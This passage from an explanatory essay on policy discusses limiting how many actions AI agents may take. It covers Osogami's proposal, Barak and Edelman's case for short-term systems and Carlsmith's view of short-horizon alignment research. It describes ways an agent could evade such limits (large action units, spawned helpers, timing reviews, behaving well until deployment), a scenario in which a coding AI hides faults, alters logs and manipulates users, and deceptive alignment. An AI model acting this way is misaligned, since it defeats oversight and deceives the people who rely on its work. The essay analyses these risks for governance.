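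Collecting the evidence would be difficult too. An agent that chooses among ten actions has 10⁹⁹⁹ possible sequences of 999 actions, and a regulator could observe only a tiny sample. The agent may also behave well for a reason that stops applying later. Osogami warns that an agent could act harmlessly until a date by which people will have deployed it. Similarly, an agent that needed 5,000 actions to escape human control might behave perfectly while its limit was 1,000. Raising the limit slowly would give people more time to notice a problem, but good behaviour at a limit of 4,999 would not prove that a limit of 5,000 was safe.

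### What counts as one action

The effect of a limit of 1,000 actions depends on what counts as an action. Osogami would probably ignore the individual tokens a model writes and its internal reasoning, and count only actions that affect the outside world, such as requests to other software and interactions with people. The table shows three possible units. It assumes that the agent types five keys a second and needs 30 seconds for each shell command, a typed instruction to a computer's operating system.

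| What counts as one action | How long 1,000 actions take | How a longer unit could stretch the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keystroke | 3 minutes 20 seconds | One shortcut pastes a whole program |
| A shell command | 8 hours 20 minutes | One command starts a script containing 10,000 others |
| Starting another agent for a day | 1,000 days if they run in turn, or one day if they run together | Each new agent starts more agents |

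For the third case, when several agents work together, Osogami would count all their actions in one action graph, which records how the actions depend on each other. If an agent starts 1,000 others and each runs 1,000 commands, the graph contains 1,001,000 actions, about a thousand times the limit. The agent could still start nine helpers that run 110 commands each, for a total of 999 actions. A central controller could keep the count, or the agents could report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to cooperate without communicating.

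Osogami's proposal deals less directly with the script. Developers would have to describe the agent's action space, state the longest sequence of actions it may carry out without human intervention, explain how they measure length, and provide evidence that shorter sequences are safe. A regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent. Osogami thinks an agent isn't ready for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to check the individual actions. A shell that accepts any command would probably fail this test, though many coding agents would be much less useful without one.

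Developers would define both the actions and the measure of length, and Osogami expects them to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work. This also gives them a reason to choose large units. Suppose an agent often makes the same 50 requests to a payment system, and its developers train it to make them all with one new tool. The number of decisions the agent makes falls from 50 to 1, but the number of requests that reach the payment system stays at 50. Learned options and chunks can therefore get around a limit on actions unless something outside the agent counts the primitive actions from a fixed list.

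Even then, the limit restricts acting more than planning. If reasoning doesn't count toward the limit, an agent could compare thousands of possible futures before its first action, and it could use all 1,000 actions to work toward a result years away.

### Actions, hours and human review

Osogami doesn't compare a limit on actions with one on elapsed time, so the comparison here is an inference. An agent can't extend a time limit by learning longer options, but it can do more within that limit by running on faster hardware or starting more copies of itself. A thousand copies working for an hour do 1,000 hours of work, so a time limit also needs a limit on how many agents can run at once.

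Human review protects against longer units only if the agent can't influence when the review happens. A rule that requires a review after every 100 decisions becomes weaker as each decision covers more time. Requiring a review whenever the agent finishes a task lets the agent influence the timing, as it can when a MONA step ends with the agent handing in its work. Hourly reviews avoid both problems, but the reviewer may not be able to keep up. Someone who needs 20 seconds to check a command can check 180 in an hour, while a fast agent might run thousands.

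A rule that combined the two limits would probably be the hardest to get around. It might require a review after an hour or 1,000 primitive actions, whichever came first, and count the actions of every helper. The reviewer would also need the power to stop the work. If the reviewer could only reset the limits, the agent could continue the same plan, just as an agent can choose the same option again after a time limit ends it. Osogami suggests that an agent that reaches its limit could consult a person and continue under careful supervision, which is stricter than resetting the count.

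Osogami suggests that the limit could be enforced by having the agent count its own actions and building the limit into its objective, so that it finishes in time or shuts down. If the limit were just a penalty in the objective, a large enough reward could outweigh it, as with the penalty for switching options. An outside counter that cuts off the agent's access would not have this weakness. Osogami leaves open how to make agents stop reliably.

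Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat agency as separate from intelligence and propose measuring and controlling it directly. A regulator could then restrict a weak system that acts very independently, but would still need a measure that developers couldn't change by redefining what counts as an action.

### Could short-term systems do most of the work?

A ban on long-term planners would sacrifice less if other systems could do nearly everything those planners can. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that people who use AI systems with short-term goals could compete with an AI that makes its own long-term plans. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another made up entirely of AI systems.

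An engineer has a short-term goal in this sense, even if the work takes months, because people can judge the bridge design or program on its merits. Nobody can judge a chief executive's strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help engineers more than executives, because complex systems become unpredictable beyond a certain point. A powerful computer can forecast tomorrow's weather far better than a simple rule can, but it is little better than the rule at forecasting the weather on a day next year.

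They also cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, lower than doctors at 7.4, but earned three times as much. This is weak evidence, because companies also choose their heads for experience and other abilities, and the scores cover only the human range.

Barak and Edelman think an AI adviser could be useful for strategy if it explained how each decision would improve something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and people would decide whether to do it. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that only a vast tree of moves and countermoves could justify, so people would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games like chess.

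They give another reason to expect short-term training to dominate. If every action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an agent gets through 100 actions 37 per cent of the time but through 1,000 only about 0.004 per cent of the time. Training would then rarely produce a success to reinforce. However, they wrote when GPT-3 was still a prominent language model, and METR has since measured models that complete tasks lasting many hours. This obstacle is therefore smaller than the example suggests, although running a company for ten years is still a very different task.

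They also doubt that short-term training would lead to long-term goals. GPT-3 could make its own text easier to predict by writing "blah" over and over, because after about ten repetitions the next one is almost certain. It doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately and used text that people had written.

### How short-term training could still lead to loss of control

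One commenter on the essay agreed that AI systems would probably have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, but described two ways such systems could still become dangerous.

In the first example, a company trains an AI to write software. Running the code gives better information than having people read it, so the company rewards the AI for low resource use and for what users report in the first hour. This also rewards code that hides faults, alters the logs or manipulates users. When the company discovers the tampering a week later, it adds those cases to the training data as examples of what not to do. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only where nobody will find out later, which requires it to take account of what people will discover a week ahead. The company wanted an AI that looked an hour ahead, but its corrections have extended the optimisation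 horizon to a week.

The commenter guessed that tampering had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a significant problem under current training methods, and put the overall risk of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent.

The second route is deceptive alignment. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to do well in training, but only a few short-term goals do. Short-term training might therefore favour an AI with long-term goals, even though it never rewards distant outcomes. The commenter considered it an open empirical question whether training would produce long-term or short-term goals.

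Another participant objected that companies would notice tampering because it would harm their business, much as they notice a dishonest employee. A third expected companies to train away the visible failures without finding the cause, leaving an AI that was better at appearing safe. The disagreement is partly about whether a company that uses a deceptive AI would suffer most of the harm itself.

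Barak conceded that nobody knows how to extract a short-term system from one trained on long-term goals, but hoped this wouldn't be necessary, because developers would train for short-term goals from the start. He also favoured work on preventing attacks, such as making software more secure, since this helps against human attackers too. The commenter agreed that defenders might win in software security even against much more capable attackers, but feared that other targets would be harder to protect. In an earlier reply, the commenter had warned that people would come to rely on AI systems for defence, and that those systems might join the attack if they had the same faults.

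An agent rewarded for the predicted long-term consequences of its actions, as with MONA's approval reward, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Edelman, in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, thought such an agent was closer to a long-term one. He suggested that if the predictions were accurate enough to show that disempowering people would be useful, the agent's earlier plans would already take this into account. With MONA, that depends on whether the overseer would approve of those plans.

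### Short-horizon systems for alignment research

Carlsmith thinks that in many cases people don't need AI systems with long-term goals for alignment research. A system can find bugs, run short experiments or write a research paper, and people can judge each piece of work soon after it is finished. People can consider the long-term effects themselves.

His main example is a person who wants to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. The person asks an AI for a plan, and then for the next step as circumstances change. The AI maximises only the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good suggestions, the AI's best strategy is to make them, and together they may achieve something the person could not achieve alone.

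The example requires the person to be better at checking plans than at making them, and the AI to be too weak to seize control of its reward. If the AI can fool the person, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, which are less dangerous than plans designed to help the AI take over.

He lists several reasons why this might not be enough. Some safety work may be too difficult for people to check, and developers may not be able to give a system only short-term goals. Someone could turn a capable short-term system into a long-term one fairly easily, or competitors might get better results by training for long-term goals directly. He also points out that ordinary safety training already concerns the distant future. A model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, but a system that ignored everything beyond its horizon would have no reason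 of its own to refuse.

### Current rules and incentives

The laws and bills that Osogami reviews set their thresholds mainly by training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required companies to report models above 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it. A California bill, SB 1047, used the same threshold and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it. None of these thresholds limits how far ahead an agent may plan or how many actions it may take.

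Developers have strong reasons to build agents that can handle longer tasks. Carlsmith expects people to want AI systems that pursue long-term goals, and thinks developers may well train such systems even if short-term ones could do the necessary alignment research. Osogami expects his proposal to slow the growth of autonomy and considers this an advantage.
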